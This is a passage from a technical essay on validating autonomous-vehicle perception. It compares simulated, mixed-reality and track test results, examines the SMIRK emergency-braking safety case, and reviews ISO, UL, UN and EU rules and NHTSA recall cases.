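| Camera system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
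| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

With the camera system, the simulator gave only false alarms on the hard course and only false confidence in the unfamiliar room. A tester who judged the simulator too strict based on the hard course would have trusted it in the unfamiliar room, where the real car always failed. No fixed safety margin could correct for both errors. On the easy course, every set-up gave the same result, so a comparison limited to easy tests would have found no difference between simulation and reality.

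In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car supplied the motion, and the camera system still failed every time on the hard course. Inaccurate vehicle physics therefore could not have been the main problem, and the simulated images are the likely cause.

For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the detected obstacles with their true positions. The real car then passed all eight runs on the hard course, and the typical gap between its path and the simulated one shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated depth data had been too clean to reveal the perception failure. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference between real and simulated failures. If the two failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

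The researchers also compared the camera images using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. In scenes with obstacles, the simulated images scored 0.21 against the real ones. The mixed-reality images scored 0.93, which is unsurprising because each is mostly a real photograph. A tester could have correctly suspected from the low score that the simulator was unreliable for the camera system, but could not have inferred whether the network would do better or worse in simulation.

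Mixed reality matched the real verdicts best, but it requires a real car in a real place, so it can't replace a simulator for running millions of scenes. We also can't tell from these experiments how large the gap would be for a full-size car with a better simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simple graphics may have widened the gap they measured.

### Looking for the same failure in real images

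Track tests need a vehicle, a site and a digital copy of that site. Many companies already have a large collection of labelled recordings, and *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to use them. Engineers describe the conditions of a simulated failure as a Scenic program. An algorithm then finds the real images whose labelled objects the program could have generated. Engineers run the perception component on these images to check whether the failure persists.

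Suppose a search in simulation finds that a network often misses pedestrians who stand beside a parked van 20 to 30 metres ahead. A query of real images finds 400 that match, and the network misses the pedestrian in 100 of them. If it misses only 2 per cent of other real pedestrians at that distance, the simulated failure probably reflects a real weakness. If it had also missed only about 2 per cent of those beside vans, the failure might have come from the way the simulator draws vans.

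The comparison needs images from many separate drives, and the algorithm can match only what the labels record. Datasets usually label the positions and classes of objects, but not the brightness of a coat, so a query could not isolate the failures found in the two-parameter search without extra labelling. If no image matches, the engineers still don't know whether the failure is real. Because the images are recordings, this method can confirm a perception error but not the crash that followed it in simulation.

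With neural reconstruction, engineers can render a recorded street from the camera's original position and run the same detector on the photograph and the rendered image. Both show the same scene, so any difference in the detections comes from the rendering. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for several object detectors and a network that maps the road. Two image scores, FID and LPIPS, were strong indicators of how differently the networks performed on real and rendered images. LPIPS compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them.

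This comparison needs a photograph from the same position, so it doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality away from the recorded route, where reconstructions are less reliable. Engineers can leave some recorded images out of the reconstruction and try to reproduce them, but these images were also taken near that route.

Lindström and colleagues also reduced the gap by training the networks further on rendered images. This is a reasonable solution if the company puts the retrained network in its cars. If it keeps the original network, the gap for the cars is unchanged.

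### What two real drives can support

Some studies use a small amount of real driving to support a much larger set of simulated results. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how well five object detectors recognise a stop sign in CARLA under different weather, light and obstructions. The detectors had to recognise the sign, with high enough average confidence, while the car still had room to stop. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a road with friction coefficient f, their stopping distance in metres is

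s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f).

At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain can therefore make the task harder even if it doesn't affect the image, because the detectors have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away.

Vassilev and colleagues found that poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors most. They describe these findings as "qualitatively validated" with data from a test vehicle. Two real drives can support that claim only weakly, by showing that an effect seen in simulation also occurs on a real road and that the test equipment works there.

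Two drives can't establish that fog and low sun matter more than other conditions. Comparing clear weather, fog, a low sun and a partly covered sign requires at least four drives, one for each condition, and several for each to separate its effect from other differences between drives. Thousands of images from one drive are no substitute for more drives. Even if the simulation had correctly predicted the result of both drives, the share of drives it predicts correctly could still be as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The ranking of conditions has therefore been shown only in CARLA.

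The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs, so some of the effect could come from the way CARLA draws fog. Testers could check this by photographing one stop sign from the same distances on clear and foggy days, then comparing the drop in the detectors' confidence with the drop in CARLA.

### When simulators disagree

Testers without access to a track can still run the same test in a second simulator. Studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that simulators can give different results for the same driving software. When the results differ, at least one of them must not match the real car's behavior, so these cases are good candidates for a track test.

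The rule for combining results from several simulators determines which kind of mistake becomes more common. Suppose two simulators each reveal 90 per cent of the real failures, and their mistakes are independent. If testers count a failure only when both simulators show it, they find 81 per cent of the real failures and have fewer false alarms. If they count a failure when either simulator shows it, they find 99 per cent but have more false alarms to investigate. The stricter rule suits engineers deciding which failures to repair, but it is a bad choice for deciding that a car is safe, because missing more real failures increases false confidence.

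Simulators often leave out the same things, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The evidence for ensembles of simulators also rarely comes from real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe digital siblings, a method that combines predictions from different simulators. Its developers evaluated it against a digital twin of a small car, which is itself a simulation. The review concludes that the reported benefits of ensembles do not establish that when simulators agree with each other, they also agree with physical tests.

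### From matching verdicts to matching failure rates

Estimating how often a car will fail requires simulated tests to give a failure probability close to the real-world one. In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this agreement called risk estimation fidelity.

A simulator can do well on such a measure and still be wrong about every single failure. Let θ be the probability of failure per scenario. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a case of false confidence, so

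θ(real) = θ(simulated) + P(false confidence) − P(false alarm).

If false confidence and false alarms each have a probability of 1 per cent, they cancel out in the estimated failure rate. The car could then fail in 1 per cent of real scenarios and 1 per cent of simulated ones, with no failures in common. The estimate would be right, but engineers who used the simulator to find faults would fix the wrong ones. The estimate could also become wrong when the car moved to a new city, where the two kinds of mistake might no longer cancel out.

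The equation also limits how small a real failure rate simulation can support. Suppose a car passes 30 million simulated scenarios, which supports a simulated failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Testers then repeat 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios with the real car and find no false confidence. This supports a probability of false confidence below 1 in 1,000, so the real failure rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. The 3,000 real tests would support nearly the same bound without any simulation. To apply the much smaller simulated rate to the real car, engineers need another reason to believe the simulator is accurate in rare conditions.

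Simulation helps more when failures are common enough to appear in the real tests. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites Sim2Val, a method that uses control variates, a standard statistical technique for correcting a small sample with a large one. Suppose the real car fails in 16 of 200 scenarios (8 per cent) and the simulated car fails in 12 of the same 200 (6 per cent). Over 100,000 scenarios, the simulated car fails in 5 per cent, so the 200 scenarios were slightly harder than average. Subtracting that difference of 1 percentage point from the real car's 8 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 7 per cent.

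This correction works even though the simulator understates the failure rate, but its precision depends on whether simulated and real failures occur in the same tests. If all 12 simulated failures are also real failures, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 750 real tests. If none are, it is only as precise as one from about 105, and the testers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

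### A matched test

A tester can check a simulator for a particular use as follows:

1. Write down the claim that the simulated results are meant to support, the conditions it covers, and the largest acceptable rate of false confidence. For example: "Of the cases this car passes in simulation, it fails at most 10 per cent on the track, in daylight at up to 60 km/h."
2. Run the simulated tests, then draw cases for the track at random from those the car passed. Choose a separate set from those it failed, to measure false alarms. Fix both lists before any track test.
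3. Install the same version of the network in the simulator and the car, including any compression for the car's computer.
4. Run each case on the track several times. The first run decides the count, and the others reveal how much the result varies.
5. Record the speeds, positions and light that actually occurred, and simulate each run again with those values, several times.
6. Compare the perception output at matching moments, especially position errors and the longest series of misses. For failed runs, replace the output with the ground truth to find out whether perception was responsible.
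7. Count how many cases passed in both places, failed in both, failed only in simulation, and failed only in reality. Report all four numbers.
8. Repeat the affected comparisons after a change to the network, the sensors or the simulator.

Rerunning the simulation in step 5 separates errors in the simulator from errors in setting up the track. If a dummy starts half a second late and the car fails, the original simulation may have passed only because its timing was different. If the rerun with the late start also fails, the mismatch came from the track setup rather than the simulator.

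For the claim in step 1, if none of 29 randomly chosen cases fails on the track, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the false-confidence rate is below 10 per cent. If 7 or more fail, the rate is very probably above 10 per cent, which disqualifies the simulator for this claim. With 1 to 6 failures, the test is inconclusive and the tester needs a larger one. On the track in Concord, one of the five cases that were safe in simulation failed in its first run, but five cases are far too few for either conclusion.

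Other claims have different disqualifying results:

| Claim based on the simulator | Result that disqualifies it |
|---|---|
| This simulated failure is a fault in the real car | The real car repeatedly passes under matching conditions |
| Network A misses fewer pedestrians than network B | On matching real images, A clearly misses more |
| The real failure rate is below a stated limit | The rate of failures seen only in reality is clearly above that limit |
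| The car is safe in all the conditions tested | The real car repeatedly fails under conditions in which the simulated car passes |

A good average does not make up for a repeatable failure under one condition. Suppose the car passes all 29 track cases, but in a later test with a low sun, the network misses the pedestrian in every real run and detects her in every simulated one. The simulator may still be suitable for tests at midday, but it cannot support any claim that includes a low sun until its developers have corrected the cause and the matched tests under those conditions agree.

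## Putting the evidence into a safety case, and how regulators judge it

A manufacturer that tests its braking system by all these methods gets separate results from simulated streets, recorded images and a test track. To argue that the car is safe enough to sell, its engineers use these results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case divides this main claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each.

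### A small safety case for the braking system

Suppose the claim is: "On city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h, the camera component detects pedestrians well enough for the car to stay more than 5 metres from them whenever a car with perfect perception could." The engineers might divide it like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car keeps its 5 metres if the component never misses more images in a row than the limit for its speed (3 at 60 km/h) | Closed-loop simulation with injected misses | The brakes are as strong as in the simulation, and pedestrians come into view at least 30 metres ahead |
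| B. The component stays within that limit on ordinary streets | Labelled recordings from many real drives | The labels are right, and future streets resemble the recorded ones |
| C. No condition in the ODD regularly pushes it over the limit | A search in simulation that also found planted faults | The search varied every condition that matters |
| D. What passes in simulation also passes in reality | Matched tests on a track | The track and the dummy resemble a street and a person |
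| E. The remaining failures are rare enough | Scenarios drawn at random from the operational distribution | The probabilities are right, and the scenarios are independent |
| F. The cars on the road match the tested one | Software records and monitoring in use | The monitoring would notice a missed pedestrian |

The assumptions matter most when new evidence arrives. If the track tests show that the simulator simulates a low sun inaccurately, D fails for those conditions, and so does C, because the search ran in the same simulator. The manufacturer can correct the simulator and repeat the search, or exclude a low sun from the ODD. If it excludes a low sun, the car must recognise one and stop driving itself, so the safety case needs another sub-claim and evidence for it.

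Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If each of the six has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole argument without assuming that the doubts are independent, an assessor would have to be more than 99 per cent confident in each sub-claim.

This example also leaves out false alarms, so a complete safety case would need evidence that they are rare. Reducing false alarms can make a system miss more pedestrians, as it did in the best-documented public example.

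### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the perception component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 documents, from the safety requirements to a log of known errors.

SMIRK's ODD is limited to driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a filter compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects anything too different from it, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones. A rejected object stays rejected for the rest of the approach.

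The simulator had eight pedestrian figures. Borg and colleagues used three for training, two for tests during development, and the last three (a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker) for the final test. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network led that test, which used 208,884 images. The table gives the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network and filter |
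|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Series of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone reported too many false positives, so it needed the filter. With the filter, the number of misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues report that the component met every requirement. As written, the last requirement allows the component to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-image series. The test allowed 3 per cent, and the component would have failed at 1 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference.

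The averages also hide a problem with one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues report misses separately for men, women and children, and the only man in the final test was the road worker. The filter raised his misses from 54 to 2,600, an increase that accounts for 92 per cent of all the misses it added. Nearly all his misses were within 50 metres. Each figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, so about 29,000 images show him within that distance, and the component missed him in roughly 9 per cent of them. That is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the filter probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar, as its designers intended.

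Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. The road worker appeared in four of them. A system that failed to brake for him in one approach out of ten would still brake in all four tests 66 per cent of the time, so the result does little to settle whether SMIRK brakes for him reliably.

The 25 scenarios were meant to include every pair of parameter values, but they can't, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it ended in the worse of the two collisions. She started 20 metres away and ran at the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. With the brakes from our braking example, it would have slowed by about 8 metres per second before the impact.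 Braking must have taken effect very late, but the test measured only the delay between the radar's warning and the braking command, which was zero. That measurement would not show a late warning. The run still passed, because the car was only required to begin braking.

Readers can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published their full results. If they had stated only that independent engineers had confirmed every requirement, they would have described the conclusion accurately, but readers could not have seen any of the problems.

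The simulated data leaves larger questions open. The 208,884 images show only three people, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform on anyone else. Each scene contains only what a script puts there, so the network was not tested on whether it would mistake a signpost or a shadow on a wall for a person. Borg and colleagues tested for false alarms mainly with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. They have not worked out how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and they warn that SMIRK must never be used in one.

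### What the standards ask of perception

ISO 26262, the older car-safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a broken cable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures that happen without a malfunction, such as when a network runs as designed but misses a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues, working from a draft of ISO 21448, explain that engineers must identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the car in known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. The engineers must then estimate how likely the car is to meet those still unknown. Falsification helps with the search, but the estimate requires random sampling or another statistical method.

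Under ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers should derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check the training and test data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For SMIRK, this would include justifying why three figures were enough for training.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. For perception, the developer must define the kinds of object the system distinguishes and argue that its misses and false detections are acceptable. The standard also requires an independent assessment.

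None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. This is reasonable because the acceptable rate depends on the vehicle. In the braking example, the vehicle can tolerate 39 misses in a row at 40 km/h but only three at 60 km/h. However, a manufacturer can therefore comply with all three standards and still choose a limit that is too lenient.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with similar content but under different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect only through national law.

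Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the treaty on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but that cannot be right for this regulation.

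The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

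The duty most relevant to perception is to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects" (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer has to work out what the camera must detect to fulfil this duty.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and manufacturers must show that each test environment is credible. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* cites two provisions on how much the tests must cover. One requires the safety case to explain how the manufacturer chose its scenarios and which measures and targets it used to judge that they cover the ODD reasonably well. The other requires the assessor to check whether the combined results from all three kinds of test support the claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. An assessor also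 has to check that the tests met their coverage target, which SMIRK's scenarios did not.

Some of the details are still being prepared. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document for both sets of rules, dated 13 November 2026, that covers test environments and the structure of safety cases. It also lists further work on credibility and testing, and a proposal from Japan on end-to-end systems. Japan is concerned, among other things, that such a system's decisions are hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. Sub-claims A and B in the small safety case would also be hard to check, because an end-to-end system may not output a list of detected objects.

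### Approving the simulator, and the European rules

In 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, its first standard for qualifying simulators used to test automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of assessment: how the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can submit the result as evidence under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

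None of the three levels is specific to cameras, so an assessor needs to know which use the qualification covers. A qualification for planning tests that use true object positions does not support a claim about detecting pedestrians.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from false or missed detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, and its examples of critical scenarios include a low sun that dazzles cameras. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss these hazards as too unusual to test. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than for a human-driven vehicle in comparable conditions.

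The European Commission's regulation also has a part on the credibility of simulation. The authority considers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the ODD and the purpose of the tests. For a perception test, accuracy should mean that the component makes similar errors on real and simulated images.

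The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has a similar annex on simulation and an appendix with an example of how to classify what a system can detect. Such a classification helps an assessor by making a claim like "detects pedestrians" specific enough to disprove with a test.

### What failures on the road reveal

Manufacturers must also collect evidence after a vehicle goes on sale. The draft UN rules require them to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires crash reports for automated driving and for some driver-assistance systems. It can investigate suspected defects, and manufacturers must recall defective vehicles, often fixing them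 with a software update. Three cases since 2023 concern what vehicles perceived.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all reportedly with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving in use. One crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to establish whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly, and opening the investigation did not mean it had found that the system couldn't.

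Random testing would have had little chance of revealing a problem that produced four known crashes among so many vehicles, but a directed test would have had a much better chance. Low sun is an obvious hazard for a camera, and testers can drive towards a dummy on a track on a clear evening. Such a test could show whether the system loses sight of the dummy and whether it warns the driver, but not how often the system fails in these ways on public roads.

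Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In San Francisco the month before, a human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In its recall report, Cruise wrote that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi moved instead of staying put.

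A standard search for failures would probably have missed this error, because it moves on to another scene once the car has hit the pedestrian. To find it, testers would have had to continue the simulation after the impact and require that the car not move while a person may be underneath it.

Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless vehicles in May 2025 because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier and noted that several vehicles had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. The vehicles may have failed to detect the objects or failed to judge that they were solid. A chain across a car park entrance is easy to set up on a test track, but a simulator can reproduce a collision with one only if its object library includes chains.

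A company can learn more from near misses than from crashes because near misses are more common. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a paper that the European Commission submitted to the UN working group tested two warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time until a collision at constant speed scored 0.832.

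These measures have a serious gap when a car monitors itself, because it calculates distances only to objects it has detected. If it passes 40 centimetres from a pedestrian and never detects her, it records no near miss. Engineers can find some missed detections by checking earlier images in the recordings. If the car first detected a pedestrian at 12 metres on an open street, she must have been in view at 30 metres, so they can count the images in which it missed her. To find people the car never detected, they need another sensor, a slower and more accurate network, or human reviewers who check randomly chosen recordings.

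### When developers choose their own tests

The manufacturer writes the requirement, picks the scenarios, often builds the simulator and decides which results go into the safety case. It knows the system best, but it also has strong reasons to find that the system passes. Those reasons can affect the results even if nobody cheats. Engineers who have spent two years on a network are unlikely to think of a pedestrian it can't recognise, and raising a limit from 1 to 3 per cent can look like a minor correction.

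One reply is that regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios, as Inside Global Tech describes, to make sure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. An audit can reveal that a limit was changed after the test, or that low sun is missing from the list of conditions. It is much less likely to reveal a hazard that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator has thought of.

Authorities can also run their own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes confirmatory testing in the assessment. Such tests are most informative if the assessor draws the cases at random after the manufacturer has frozen the software. If the car fails in 5 per cent of the cases in the ODD, 20 random tests have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one failure, and 59 tests have a 95 per cent chance. A few demonstrations on a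 route the manufacturer knows in advance provide far less evidence.

An independent set of test images is harder to arrange for cars than for most software. The images depend on the camera, its lens and its position on the vehicle, so a set made with one car may be unsuitable for another. In practice, the assessor can instead select the manufacturer's raw recordings from random dates and places and pay other people to label them.

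The collection also has to stay secret, and the number of attempts has to be limited. A component with a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

Independent testing also has limits. Engineers from another company led SMIRK's final test, using images that nobody had used in development, and still reported that SMIRK met every requirement. An assessor provides much better protection if they can reject the manufacturer's requirement as well as check the component against it.

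### Questions for an assessor

1. Which speeds, light, weather and people does the claim cover, and how does the car notice that it has left those conditions?
2. When did the manufacturer fix each limit, and did any limit change after a test?
3. How does the limit on missed pedestrians follow from the car's speed and brakes?
4. How many separate drives, places and people are in the test data? (The number of images is a poor substitute.)
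5. What is the result for the worst group of pedestrians, and how many examples does it rest on?
6. What do the safety filters reject, and how often is it a real person?
7. Which faults did the testers plant to check their search, and which of those did it miss?
8. Under which conditions did the simulator and the track disagree about what the camera detected?
9. Does the car run exactly the version of the network that the manufacturer tested, including any compression?
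10. What happens in the tests after a collision?
11. If a car in service passes close to a pedestrian without detecting her, how will the manufacturer find out?
12. Which result would make the manufacturer withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to stop the cars?
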